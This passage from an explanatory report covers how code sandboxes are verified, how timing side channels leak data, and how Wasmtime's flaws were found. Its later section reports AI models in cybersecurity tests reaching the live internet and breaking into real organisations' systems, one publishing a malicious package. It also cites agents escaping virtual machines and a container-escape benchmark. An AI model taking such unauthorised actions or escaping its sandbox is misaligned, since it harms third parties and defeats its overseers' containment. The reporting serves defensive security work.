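| Capability to read memory | Everything it can read there is safe |
| Entry point, which a program can call but not look inside | The code behind it runs safely whenever the caller supplies safe values |

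The contract then states that if every register holds a value that is safe to share, the machine runs safely, whatever the program. "Safely" means the program never breaks the rules the host has registered about the host's data. The program may still crash or run for ever.

Suppose the manager's launcher lets the sales program read at most 1,000 records, and keeps the count in private memory. It gives the program one entry point, which returns a record and adds one to the count, or refuses if the count has reached 1,000. Somebody has to prove that these few lines of code never let the count exceed the limit and never give out a capability to the count itself. The universal contract covers the sales program, which may call the entry point in any order and any number of times.

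Cerisier extends this approach to enclaves, which are protected components that can prove their identity. In one example, a client needs the result of a long calculation and must rely on an untrusted program to start the enclave and return its answer. The processor attests to the enclave's identity with a hash, a short fingerprint of its code. Rousseau and colleagues prove that if the client's checks succeed, the answer is correct, whatever code the untrusted program runs.

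This works only because somebody has verified the enclave's own code, so Cerisier can't guarantee the result of a calculation that an AI system wrote and nobody has examined. The model also assumes that two different pieces of code never have the same hash. Real hash functions only make such a collision extremely hard to find.

*Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* applies a similar idea to programming languages. It gives machine-checked proofs for sealers, membranes and revocable forwarders in a language where several parts of a program can run at once. Untrusted code can't break a program's internal rules, provided the program hands out only properly wrapped objects. Murray's model checker had found faults in these same patterns, but careful versions can evidently work. The proofs don't carry over to versions written differently.

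### Proofs for WebAssembly

Wasm has had a precise mathematical definition since its early days, which makes it easier to prove things about than most languages. In 2018 Conrad Watt translated that definition into Isabelle and proved that validation is sound, meaning that a module that passes validation never reaches a point in its execution where the rules give no next step. The work also exposed errors in the official specification, which the standard's editors corrected.

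Watt's theorem concerns Wasm instructions, but a computer runs the machine code that a compiler makes from them. If the compiler drops a bounds check, a valid module can read the host's memory. In 2022 Jay Bosamiya and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University presented two compilers designed to prevent this. vWasm has a machine-checked proof that the code it produces from any module stays inside the sandbox. rWasm translates the module into the safe part of the Rust language and relies on Rust's checks. Its output runs faster than vWasm's, but the Rust compiler becomes part of the trusted computing base. Both compilers are designed to guarantee containment, not correct translation, so a compiled sales program could still add up the sales wrongly.

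A guest also reaches the host through WASI, and a mistake in the runtime's file functions could expose the payroll even if the compiler had no bugs. Evan Johnson and colleagues published WaVe, a WASI runtime written in Rust, in 2023. An automatic verifier checks that its functions access only the guest's own memory and the files and network connections that the host allows. WaVe depends on the operating system to carry out its requests correctly.

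### A proof that fell behind its code

Wasmtime uses neither vWasm nor WaVe. Its main compiler is Cranelift. In peer-reviewed conference papers, researchers have verified one important part of Cranelift, the lowering rules, which translate its internal instructions into instructions for a particular processor.

Wasmtime 32.0.0 changed some of these rules, and nobody updated the formal model to match. One change contained a mistake: on 64-bit Arm processors, Cranelift could mistranslate a guest's access to its own memory, allowing the guest to escape the sandbox. The flaw remained until April 2026, when the Wasmtime team found it and ten other flaws with AI tools. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) rates the Arm flaw critical, with a score of 9.0. When the team updated the model, the verification flagged the same bug.

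The theorem was still true, but it covered rules that Wasmtime no longer used. Running the check automatically on every change would presumably have caught the mistake before release, and the Bytecode Alliance now plans to do this. The machine-checked proofs for CHERI show that this is feasible. Nienhuis and colleagues reran them regularly as the design changed, and a full check took only 25 minutes.

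The case also shows how easily people overstate what a proof covers. The Bytecode Alliance writes in its list of Wasmtime's security practices that the Cranelift code generator "has been formally verified", but explains further down the same announcement that the verification covers the lowering rules. A manager who read only the list could reasonably conclude that this flaw was impossible.

Wasmtime's developers continuously test the compiler with random programs on other processors, but the service they use doesn't support 64-bit Arm. They don't know whether testing on Arm would have found the bug.

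### Hardware, configuration and policy

All these theorems assume that the hardware is correct. The CHERI proofs cover the definition of the instruction set, and a chip that departs from that definition can break the guarantee. Nienhuis and colleagues generated a few thousand tests from their model, ran them on their own hardware design and found a security-relevant bug in it.

seL4 has reduced its assumptions over time. The original proofs depended on the C compiler, but seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that on some processors an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output. The remaining assumptions include the code that starts the machine, some hand-written assembly code and the handling of the processor's caches. People have reviewed that code thoroughly, but nobody has proved it correct.

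The proofs do not cover every system that runs seL4. According to seL4's overview of its proofs, not every property holds for every platform and configuration. Andronick makes the same point in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean*, addressing people who assume that downloading seL4 gives them a verified kernel. Even with a verified kernel, isolation depends on the design of the rest of the system and how it starts up.

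The layers don't automatically protect one another either. If the manager runs the sales program in Wasmtime on an ordinary desktop, the seL4 and CHERI theorems don't apply. The desktop's kernel has no comparable proof, and a flaw in it could expose the payroll even if Wasmtime were correct.

The theorems also take the policy as given. If the manager's policy mistakenly let the sales program write to the payroll records, seL4 could allow the program to change everyone's salary without violating the integrity theorem. Somebody still has to check the policy, which means reading four arrows for the sales report but can be a lot of work for a large system.

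## What can leak out of a sandbox that works as designed?

The sales program could stay within its two grants, in a bug-free sandbox, and still pass on what it has read. An observer may be able to learn something from how long a program takes to run or from the parts of the machine it shares with other programs. The proofs for seL4 and CHERI don't cover timing, and neither does TACIT's guarantee.

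### Lampson's list of leaks

Lampson's 1973 note concerns a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on private data. The service might do its job badly, or it might leak the data to the program's owner. Unlike bad work, which produces the wrong output, a leak usually leaves no evidence.

Lampson collected examples of leaks and sorted the channels into three classes:

| Class | What it covers | Lampson's examples |
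|---|---|---|
| Storage | Anything the system stores that the service can write and an outsider can read | Data the service remembers between uses, permanent and temporary files, messages to other programs, locks that show whether a file is in use |
| Legitimate | Output that the service is supposed to produce | The bill for its work |
| Covert | Effects that nobody intended for communication | The load the service puts on the system |

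The sales program's two grants close most of the storage channels and leave the report as its legitimate channel, but they don't restrict the load the program puts on the machine.

Lampson then looked for conditions under which nothing could leak. He took it for granted that the service keeps no memory from one use to the next. Forbidding it to call any other program would then be enough, but this is impractical, because even sharing the processor involves the operating system. He proposed three rules instead:

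- Transitivity: if the service calls another program, that program must be either trusted or confined too.
- Masking: the customer determines everything that the service puts into its legitimate and covert channels.
- Enforcement: the operating system makes the service's effects match what the customer specified, for instance by slowing it down.

Under masking, the customer would work out the bill in advance from published prices, so the service could not use it to send a message. To mask timing, the customer might specify that the job takes exactly ten minutes, and the operating system would hold back the result until then. Lampson expected enforcement to take a lot of resources, so a customer who could accept some leakage might prefer to limit how fast the covert channels can carry data.

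All this depends on knowing which channels exist, and Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls proving that an operating-system kernel satisfied a standard security model, then hearing from the kernel's designer that a program could signal by using up the disk quota. seL4's information-flow proof has since settled the question for storage channels, within a restrictive configuration. But *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) points out that the proof covers only the parts of the machine that the kernel touches. Processors also contain a lot of state that is hidden from the kernel.

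### Sending and observing

Researchers now use "covert channel" more broadly than Lampson did, to mean any unintended path that a program deliberately uses to send information out. In a side channel, a program leaks secrets unintentionally, and an observer learns them from effects such as timing.

The sales program reads confidential sales records, so it could send them through a covert channel to a program that has network access. It also shares a processor with the payroll program, so it might obtain salary information through a side channel. Both take deliberate effort, which ordinary buggy code is unlikely to involve, so these channels are mainly a concern when the author might be hostile.

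A covert channel also needs a receiver. This is a real obstacle on the manager's computer, but less of one on a shared cloud machine, where anyone can rent space. Millen describes covert channels as difficult to exploit, and says that for many years nobody answered the question of whether anyone malicious had ever tried, until Bob Morris said at a workshop that someone had.

### How discarded work leaves traces

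*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that a program could learn through side channels about memory it isn't allowed to read. Until then, most researchers had thought of side channels as a problem for code that handles secrets, such as encryption software.

Suppose a sandbox gives a program 100 bytes, numbered 0 to 99, and the program asks for byte 150. The sandbox compares 150 with the limit and refuses. But if the limit has to come from main memory, it may take several hundred processor cycles to arrive. Rather than wait, a fast processor saves a checkpoint, predicts the result of the comparison and carries on as if the prediction were correct, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction was wrong, the processor returns to the checkpoint and discards the results, so the program never receives byte 150.

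But discarded work can leave changes in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. If those changes depend on byte 150, a program that can measure how long later operations take may be able to infer the byte. Schwarzl and Pedersen, in *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, compare this to a hiker who takes a wrong turn and walks back, leaving footprints in the mud.

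Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019), in *Spectre is here to stay*, explain with a simple model why this is more than a bug in particular chips. Let σ be everything about the machine that a program can see directly, and μ the machine's full internal state, including its caches and predictions. A function R gives the visible state for each internal one. Many internal states look the same from outside but run at different speeds:

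R(μ₁) = R(μ₂) = σ, but time(μ₁) ≠ time(μ₂)

A program with a clock can tell μ₁ from μ₂ and so learn something about earlier events. Caches and predictors exist to create such differences in speed, so any optimisation of this kind is a potential channel. A proof can be correct and still miss the leak if it covers only σ and leaves out μ, as the soundness proof for Wasm validation does.

### Programs that share a process

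An operating system normally gives each process its own memory, and the processor enforces the boundary. Language-level sandboxes such as Joe-E, JavaScript isolates and Wasm runtimes can hold many programs in one process and use software checks to keep them apart. Speculative execution can run code before those checks finish, so these sandboxes are the most vulnerable to it.

Mcilroy and colleagues, who worked on Chrome's V8 engine at Google, concluded that on current hardware these leaks "defeat all language-enforced confidentiality" and that untrusted code could read all the memory in its own process. Chrome therefore stopped relying on V8 to protect secrets and put different websites in separate processes.

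Cloudflare instead runs thousands of customers' programs in one process on Workers, its service for running customers' code on servers around the world, because a separate process for each program would take longer to start and use more resources. To make leaks impractical, Cloudflare froze the clock while a program is calculating, banned shared memory and multiple threads, and added a detector that moves suspicious programs into their own processes. An earlier study had measured a leak of 120 bits per hour.

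In *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested the live system with these defences active and leaked data at 12 bits per second, 360 times the earlier rate, with about 99% accuracy. They read an access token belonging to a second program that they had set up themselves for the test. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had used the weakness maliciously. The frozen clock failed because a program with network access can get the time from elsewhere. The detector failed partly because it isolated a program only after its run had ended.

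The tests date from 2024 and early 2025, and Cloudflare has since strengthened its defences. Corry and Gupta, in *Safe in the sandbox*, describe a processor feature called memory protection keys, which can block access to parts of a process's own memory. About 12 keys are available for thousands of programs. If Cloudflare assigns them at random, the chance that two programs have different keys is

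11 ÷ 12 ≈ 92%

and the hardware blocks a read from one to the other in those cases. Cloudflare now also arranges the keys so that programs close together in memory never share one. This protects fully against one common kind of fault, in which a program reaches a limited distance beyond its own memory. Schwarzl and Pedersen say plainly that the keys are not a complete answer to Spectre.

### Hardening the compiler

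Another option is to compile the guest so that even code the processor runs because of a wrong prediction stays inside the sandbox. *Swivel* (Disselkoen, Moghimi and colleagues, 2021) does this for Wasm, with one version for existing processors and another that uses security features in newer Intel chips. Each version has a randomised mode, which makes some attacks harder, and a deterministic mode, which is designed to eliminate them. The table compares these with compilers that insert barriers, which are instructions that make the processor wait instead of predicting. The test programs come from SPEC 2006, a standard set for measuring speed.

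| Method | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Swivel, randomised, existing processors | At most 10.3% |
| Swivel, randomised, newer Intel features | At most 6.1% |
| Swivel, deterministic, existing processors | 3.3% to 86.1% |
| Swivel, deterministic, newer Intel features | 8.0% to 240.2% |
| Barriers wherever the program can branch to | 1.8 to 7.3 times |
| Barriers at every read from memory | 7.3 to 19.6 times |

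The randomised modes add little running time, but Disselkoen and colleagues say that against the harder attacks these modes only raise Wasm's isolation to the level of separate processes. Getting the stronger guarantee can more than triple a program's running time. That slowdown would hardly matter for a monthly sales report, but it would matter to a cloud company with thousands of customers on each machine.

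Swivel's guarantee assumes that the compiler and runtime are correct. It doesn't cover some related processor flaws, which Disselkoen and colleagues say recent processor designs had already fixed. They took their measurements in June 2020, so the overhead on current processors may differ.

### Separate processes and virtual machines

Chrome's approach uses the processor's memory protection to separate programs. This is a clear improvement, but Disselkoen and colleagues note that one process can still influence the processor's predictions while another is running, and make it leak its own data. Operating system developers and chip makers have added defences since 2018, but researchers keep finding gaps in them.

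In 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich found a leak between virtual machines and their host. According to OODA Loop's *VMScape*, the researchers' demonstration leaked 32 bytes per second and extracted a disk encryption key in about 18 minutes. Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* lists AMD's Zen processors and several generations of Intel processors as affected. It also warns that a program inside a virtual machine may be able to use the hypervisor as a confused deputy against that machine's own kernel. Unlike Hardy's compiler, which misused its permission to write a file, the hypervisor does nothing that would look wrong in its code. Linux now clears the processor's predictions before the host program resumes.

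Clearing the predictions is not always enough either. Trujillo and Yan found in *TONTOU* that something can contaminate the predictions again after the processor clears them and before it uses them. The revocable membrane had the same type of fault, since access could change between the check and the forwarding. On one older AMD design with the latest defences, Trujillo and Yan read the kernel's memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 92% accuracy.

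AMD told Trujillo and Yan that it would fix the problem with a kernel patch, while Intel confirmed the behaviour but didn't consider a fix necessary. When other researchers reported a new way to leak data on all Zen processors, AMD (2026) replied that its existing guidance for software covered it. Whoever runs the sandbox therefore has to follow that guidance and keep the system patched.

Separate processes still help despite these results. An attacker has to get past more defences than in a shared process, and vendors fix many of the gaps. But a virtual machine doesn't guarantee secrecy on shared hardware.

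### Taking away the clock

A program can't learn anything from timing if it can't measure time. This is why browser makers reduced the precision of their clocks after Spectre. Millen describes an older technique, "fuzzy time", which adds small random errors to the system's clock. Mcilroy and colleagues showed that blurring the clock is not enough, because a program can amplify even a tiny timing difference until a coarse clock can detect it.

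Ge and colleagues consider removing the clock altogether infeasible "except in extremely constrained scenarios", and Schwarzl and colleagues see no way to do it for a program that may contact other machines. The sales report is one such constrained scenario, because the program needs no network and only one thread, and the manager could type in the date instead of granting access to the clock.

Deterministic execution makes a program's output depend only on its inputs, so the output is the same however fast or slow the machine runs. The system gives the program a virtual clock that advances with the program's own progress. Services that deal with the outside world need something more elaborate. StopWatch, for example, runs three copies of everything and reports each event at the median of the copies' times. Ge and colleagues describe it as effective but very slow.

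Even a deterministic program, which has no clock, can send information through how long it runs, because an observer outside the sandbox can measure that. Lampson's enforcement rule deals with this by releasing the result at a time fixed in advance.

### Time protection in seL4

The operating system can also try to remove the differences in timing themselves. Ge and colleagues call this time protection, by analogy with memory protection, and built a version of it for seL4. It keeps groups of programs apart in several ways:

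- When the processor switches from one group to another, the kernel clears the caches and predictors inside the processor core.
- Each group gets its own part of the larger caches, so neither can push out the other's data.
- Each group also gets its own copy of the kernel, because shared kernel code leaves traces in the cache too.
- Every switch takes the same length of time, since clearing a cache would otherwise take longer if the previous program had changed a lot of data.
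- A device can't interrupt one group's turn on behalf of another.

In one test on an Intel processor, two programs communicated through traces left by a shared kernel at 395 bits per second. With time protection, the measured leak fell from 0.79 bits per attempt to 0.0006, which would be about 0.3 bits per second at one attempt every two milliseconds. Ge and colleagues call that "closed or negligible", though by their own statistical test it was slightly more than noise would explain. A larger leak remained in one of the processor's caches, and they suspect it comes from a feature that fetches data in advance and that software can't fully control.

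Dividing the caches slowed most of the test programs by less than 2% on the Intel processor. When Ge and colleagues gave the most affected program half the cache and made it take turns with an attacking program, complete time protection slowed it by 5.5%. These figures leave out what may be the largest slowdown, which comes from running only one group at a time, even on a processor with several cores. Stopping covert channels requires this because groups running together could signal through their use of the connection to memory. Running one group at a time is impractical for cloud companies, so Ge and colleagues aim to stop only side channels in the cloud, where a program can usually send data over the network anyway.

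Better hardware would help. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) added a single instruction to an open-source processor design with a commercial background. The instruction lets an experimental version of seL4 clear nearly all the hidden state inside the core. In their tests, the channels through two caches and a branch predictor became indistinguishable from noise. The average slowdown was 1.0%. The processor is a promising prototype that ran at 50 MHz on a programmable test chip, so the manager can't buy it.

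Tests like these only cover channels that somebody has thought of. A proof could cover more, but *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that seL4's existing verification does not model time. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) presents a model of time protection that researchers could connect to the information-flow proofs. It also says that no proof of freedom from timing channels existed yet.

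### What a slow leak can carry

Since none of these defences reliably stops every leak, it matters how much a slow one can carry. The least time a secret takes to leak is its size in bits divided by the channel's capacity in bits per second:

| Secret | 0.001 bits per second | 120 bits per hour | 1 bit per second | 12 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no fact | 17 minutes | 30 seconds | 1 second | Under 0.1 seconds |
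| A 256-bit key | 3 days | 2 hours | 256 seconds | 21 seconds |
| A payroll file of 1 megabyte | 250 years | 8 years | 3 months | 8 days |

An old American government guideline treated 100 bits per second as a high rate for a leak, because many computer terminals ran at that speed. Millen objected that an organisation's most valuable secret is probably an encryption key, which would leak quickly even at one bit per second.

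In practice an attacker usually needs longer than the table suggests, because finding the secret takes time. At 32 bytes per second, a 256-bit key would take one second to read, but the ETH Zurich demonstration needed about 18 minutes. After the earlier study of Workers, Cloudflare reasoned that an attack lasting days or weeks would probably fail, because memory contents change and it restarts every process at least once a week, but it decided not to rely on that argument. The later jump to 12 bits per second suggests Cloudflare was right, since a measured rate is only the fastest anyone has achieved so far.

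Slow leaks mainly threaten secrets that are short, valuable and slow to change, such as the manager's cloud key, passwords, or a single fact like whether the company is about to be sold. The full payroll file is fairly safe, but one director's salary is not. Changing secrets frequently helps only if the channel is slow enough. A 256-bit token that expires after an hour would lose fewer than four bits at a thousandth of a bit per second, but at one bit per second the whole token would leak in under five minutes.

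Slowing the channel therefore delays a leak, but nobody can be sure for how long. However fast the channel is, a program can't leak a key that never reaches the hardware it shares. Keeping the key off that hardware takes more than denying access to a file. The two grants already stop the sales program from opening the file that holds the cloud key, but if another program on the same machine has loaded the key into memory, speculative execution might still expose it. The manager's safest course is to keep the key on a different machine.

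Some programs need to use a key, for example to fetch data from a cloud account. Schwarzl and colleagues discuss LeakLess, a design that stores secrets in a separate process or on another machine. The program sends its request without the key, and a trusted component adds the key before the request goes out. Programmers have to mark which values are secret, and Schwarzl and colleagues are unsure whether the design would work at Cloudflare's scale.

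No such component can protect data that the program has to read to do its job, such as the figures the sales program adds up. The manager can at least remove what the report doesn't need, such as customers' names and bank details, before the program starts.

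## How have sandboxes failed in practice?

Timing channels leak data even from sandboxes that work as designed. Sandboxes also fail when people make mistakes building them or setting them up. Security advisories are the best public record of these mistakes. In them, software maintainers announce a flaw, rate its severity from 0 to 10 and list the affected versions. A score of 9 or more is critical.

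The code that enforces the sandbox can have bugs, for example if a compiler gets a bounds check wrong. Even if the sandbox's rules are right, the runtime can translate a grant incorrectly for the host's operating system, so that access to one folder becomes access to the whole disk. Operators can also misconfigure software that works correctly, leaving open a path they meant to close.

### Errors in the enforcing code

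On 9 April 2026 the Wasmtime team published 12 advisories. According to the Bytecode Alliance, that was three times as many as in all of 2025, and it doubled the number of critical advisories in the project's history. The team had found 11 of the flaws in three weeks with AI tools, and a user had found the other, a minor one, in ordinary use.

Engineers from Mozilla, the University of California San Diego, Akamai and F5 ran the search. They built a system of several AI agents that read Wasmtime's source code, looked for possible flaws and tried to reproduce each one to weed out false alarms. They pointed the agents mainly at the two compilers, Cranelift and the newer Winch, and at the parts of the runtime where Rust's safety checks don't apply.

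| Part of Wasmtime | Flaws found with AI | Most serious outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Winch compiler | 4, one critical | A guest could access the host's memory |
| Cranelift compiler | 2, one critical | A guest could read and change the host's memory |
| Passing text between components | 3 | A guest could make the host write outside the guest's memory, or crash it |
| Other runtime code | 2 | A guest could crash the host, or see data left over from another guest |

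Most of the flaws turned up in the first week, and none after the second. The agents also found many minor bugs that did not affect security.

Both critical flaws affected only Arm processors. The Bytecode Alliance says that production systems have historically used Cranelift on x86-64, the processor type in most PCs and servers, more than any other combination, and that it gets the most scrutiny. It is mildly encouraging that neither critical flaw affected it, since this suggests that scrutiny works. The three text-handling flaws also suggest this. Wasmtime had fixed tests for both valid and invalid text, but its continuous testing with random inputs covered only valid text. The maintainers think that random tests with invalid text could have caught all three.

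One of those three flaws also shows the value of a second barrier. The flaw could make the host misplace a write by up to 4 GiB from the start of the guest's memory. By default, Wasmtime reserves that range for the guest, so the misplaced write would hit an unusable address and crash the host instead of corrupting another program's data. A host that had reduced the reservation to save address space could have lost that protection.

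Wasmtime releases a new major version about once a month, so version numbers show roughly how long each flaw lasted. The critical flaw in Winch dates back to version 25.0.0, according to CraftedSignal's *Wasmtime Winch Compiler Aarch64 Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026), and the team fixed it in 43.0.1, so it was in released versions for about a year and a half. It exposed only hosts that had chosen Winch over the default compiler, Cranelift. The critical flaw in Cranelift first appeared in 32.0.0 and lasted about a year. Cranelift's formal model could have revealed it sooner if somebody had kept the model up to date.

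In October the team fixed another two critical flaws in Cranelift, as The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reports. One affected only Arm, but the other could let a guest escape on any processor, including x86-64. Version 43.0.0, released shortly before the April advisories, did not contain the second flaw, so a search of the newest code would probably have missed it. The older 36 series, which still receives security fixes, kept the flaw until 36.0.19, so users who installed the April fix for that series remained exposed for about another six months. On 4 December, OffSeq's *wasmtime · Cranelift* (2026) listed another critical flaw in the compiler, with a score of 9.8 and a fix in version 51.0.1.

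Other kinds of sandbox have failed too. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports that in October a researcher found a previously unknown flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that many virtual machines depend on. Vercel, a cloud company, runs customers' code, including code that AI agents write, in small virtual machines, and had offered rewards to anyone who could break out of them. The researcher says the flaw gave code inside a virtual machine complete control of the computer hosting it. Vercel's chief executive confirmed the flaw, but the company had not yet published the technical details.

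AI models can find and use such weaknesses. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) presents a UK AI Security Institute benchmark of 18 escape tasks with planted weaknesses. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved every task at least once. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), Dinaburg reports for the security company Trail of Bits that an AI agent escaped from a virtual machine three times, the last time after Dinaburg had rebuilt the virtual machine's software from the latest source code.

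### When a grant means something else to the host

The file-access flaws that the Wasmtime team disclosed in 2026 arose when the runtime turned a guest's request into a request to the operating system. None of them involved a guest forging a WASI handle.

This step is difficult because the runtime has to account for each operating system's rules about files, and the details differ between Linux, macOS and Windows. For example, a folder can contain links that lead elsewhere on the disk, and the same file can have two names in different folders. Permission to add and remove files in a folder is also separate from permission to change the files' contents.

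stack.watch's *Bytecodealliance Bytecodealliance* collects the public descriptions of these flaws, including the following four:

| Listed in 2026 | What the host had granted | What a guest could do | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Permission to add and remove files in a folder, but only to read their contents | Alter the files | Hosts that combined these two permissions |
| July | Files to read but not change | Overwrite them | Hosts using any of the three WASI releases |
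| 22 October | Write access to one folder | Read and change any file the host could access | macOS and older Linux kernels |
| 28 October | Write access to one folder | Move other folders on the host into its own, then read or change them | macOS and FreeBSD |

Fixing the June flaw took a single line of code, which shows how small such a mistake can be. The team released the fix on 21 May, and *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21* (Crichton, 2026) rated the problem high, one step below critical. The flaw didn't affect Wasmtime's own command-line tool, but only because it gave guests full permission on every file in a granted folder anyway.

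The first flaw listed in October could have let the sales program, if malicious, read and change the manager's payroll files on an affected Mac. The program would have needed only its write access to an empty output folder, which had looked harmless. A stricter grant would have protected the manager even though nobody yet knew about the flaw. If the program had printed its report for the host to save, it would have had no folder to write to, and it could have read outside files only if suitable links already existed in the sales folder.

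Miller's rule that only connectivity begets connectivity still holds in these cases, but the graph of references shown to the guest omitted connections in the host's file system that the runtime had failed to block. Joe-E's designers faced a similar problem when they decided which of Java's file methods to allow.

Grants for network access have failed in the same way. stack.watch lists another flaw that let a guest send data to addresses that the host had only allowed it to receive data from. In another case, a guest could bypass the host's list of permitted websites if its requests went through certain intermediary servers. The intermediary was a confused deputy because it would contact the forbidden site on the guest's behalf.

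Julia's *Wasmtime doesn't fully sandbox all the Windows device filenames* describes an older flaw of this type. Windows reserves certain file names for devices, such as printers and modems, in every folder. Wasmtime blocked the usual names but missed some variants, so a guest with access to any folder could reach devices connected to the computer.

A fix helps only when it reaches the people who run the software. Debian's *CVE-2026-58494* (2026) tracks the July flaw in Debian, a widely used version of Linux. Debian's development branch has the fix, but the tracking page still marks Wasmtime 26.0.1, the version in the release called trixie, as vulnerable. Version 26 is too old, though, to contain the critical Cranelift flaw that appeared in 32.0.0.

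### Tests that were connected to the internet

AI companies test how well their models can break into computers, and they run these tests on machines that are supposed to have no connection to the outside world. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that three models had reached the internet during such tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In September Anthropic (2026) reported a fourth incident. Irregular, one of Anthropic's testing partners, had built all the tests involved.

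In each test, the model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. According to its instructions, it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither company knew about it.

The models did real damage. One gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. Another published a malicious package in a public software library, where it was available for about an hour and was run by 15 real systems. The four incidents covered seven test runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person watching the network traffic would have had time to step in.

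The models used a path that was already open, and no sandbox software broke. By contrast, in an incident that OpenAI disclosed a few days before Anthropic's first report, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of an isolated test environment.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way about signs that the targets were real, and had pursued their task recklessly. But it still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Telling a model that it has no internet access can influence its behaviour, but doesn't prevent it from connecting.

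Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs and identified three of the incidents. That search missed a set of records that contained the fourth, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no further incident of similar or worse severity. When Anthropic published its first report, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion on its own.

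Anthropic says that careful checks of every possible internet connection before the tests began, or live monitoring, could have prevented the incidents. The default matters too, because mistakes that withhold access tend to be easier to notice than mistakes that leave it open. If the manager's host doesn't supply a function that a Wasm program imports, the program doesn't start, and somebody investigates. But if an operator forgets to disconnect a container from the network, everything appears to work, and the mistake can stay hidden for months.

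Some incidents resemble sandbox failures but aren't. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so it misused a power it legitimately had. A program could do the same if its output misled a trusted tool.

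### Are the flaws running out?

The April review supports the hopeful view that a mature program has a limited number of serious flaws, and that each one the maintainers repair stays fixed unless someone reintroduces it. AI tools found flaws that had survived a year or more of expert review and automatic testing, then stopped finding new ones after two weeks. If maintainers run the same search before each release, they can remove flaws before an attacker sees the code. Wasmtime's maintainers plan to scan the code continuously and to require an AI search before any new feature gets their highest level of support.

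Attackers have the same tools, though, and they need only one flaw, which they can use against every host that hasn't installed the fix. This worries the maintainers. In May, Schneidereit (2026) started a discussion, *Should we rethink our disclosure policy?*, in which they reconsidered their habit of announcing a security release three days in advance. The announcement gives users time to prepare, but it also reveals that a flaw exists. Alex Crichton, who had led the repairs in April, feared that anybody who saw such a notice could run an AI model and "more-or-less figure it out right the[n] and there". The maintainers considered privately warning a list of companies that depend on Wasmtime. They gave about one day's public notice of the 21 May release, down from three days for the April release.

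The record since April doesn't settle the matter, but it is evidence against the strongest version of the hopeful view. When a search stops producing results, those models have found what they can in the code they examined, but a better model, or the same one directed at different code, might find more. The April search concentrated on the compilers and the core of the runtime, so the later flaws in file handling are not very surprising. The critical compiler flaws of October and December are harder to reconcile with the hopeful view, except for the one that was already absent from the newest version.

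The code also keeps changing. Of the 42 Wasmtime flaws that stack.watch dates to October and November 2026, 23 affect only versions released after May (46.0.0 and later). Many concern WASI 0.3 and other new features. Even if any one version has a finite number of flaws, new ones will keep appearing if developers add them as fast as they remove them. The hopeful view is therefore more plausible for a small runtime that changes slowly than for one that gains features every month.

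A host can benefit from this by offering its guests less. According to stack.watch, one flaw from July could not affect hosts that gave guests no access to files, and one from October could affect only hosts that had switched on support for Wasm exceptions. The sales program makes no web requests, so its host can leave out the code that handles them, along with any flaws in that code. Least authority usually serves to limit what a guest can do with working functions, but it also reduces the number of broken functions the guest can reach.

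### Why advisory counts are not failure rates

The number of advisories can be a misleading measure of a sandbox's safety. The site stack.watch lists 65 flaws in Bytecode Alliance software in 2026, compared with six in 2025, but this does not necessarily mean that the software became about eleven times as dangerous in a year.

A failure rate needs a denominator, such as the number of untrusted programs that hosts ran or the number of attacks they faced, and advisories don't provide one. They usually describe what an attacker could do but not how often anyone has done it. A flaw gets one advisory whether attackers exploit it a thousand times or never.

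The count also depends on how hard people look. Wasmtime's total jumped in April because engineers spent three weeks searching, but most of the flaws they found had been there before the search began. Users who installed the fixes were safer than they had been before the advisories came out. A runtime with no advisories might be very well built, or it might be that nobody has searched it as thoroughly.

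Maintainers also differ in what they report. Wasmtime treats it as a vulnerability if a guest can crash the host or use up its memory, as OSV's *JLSEC-2026-1352* (2026) notes. Many of the flaws that stack.watch lists for 2026 are of this kind. They matter to a cloud company, because one customer's program could interrupt service for everyone else, but they matter less to the manager, who could restart the sales report. A project that reported only escapes would have a much shorter list, even if its code were no better.

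The dates and totals need careful reading. Of the 65 flaws, 34 are dated October, 15 of them on the same day, although Wasmtime had already fixed some of them in earlier releases. The total also includes three flaws in a different runtime, WebAssembly Micro Runtime, one of which could let a malicious module corrupt the host's memory while the module was still loading.

Severity scores help separate crashes from escapes, but their averages are not very informative. The average on stack.watch was 8.2 in 2022, when the list had only eight flaws. It was 3.9 in 2025 and rose to 6.1 in 2026.

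The manager of a particular host has to read the individual advisories to tell whether a flaw affects it. That depends on the version it runs, the processor, the operating system, the compiler and the functions available to guests. Someone using Cranelift on an x86-64 PC could ignore both critical flaws of April 2026, but someone using the same version of Wasmtime on an Arm server had to update immediately.

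## What harm can code do with the powers it needs?

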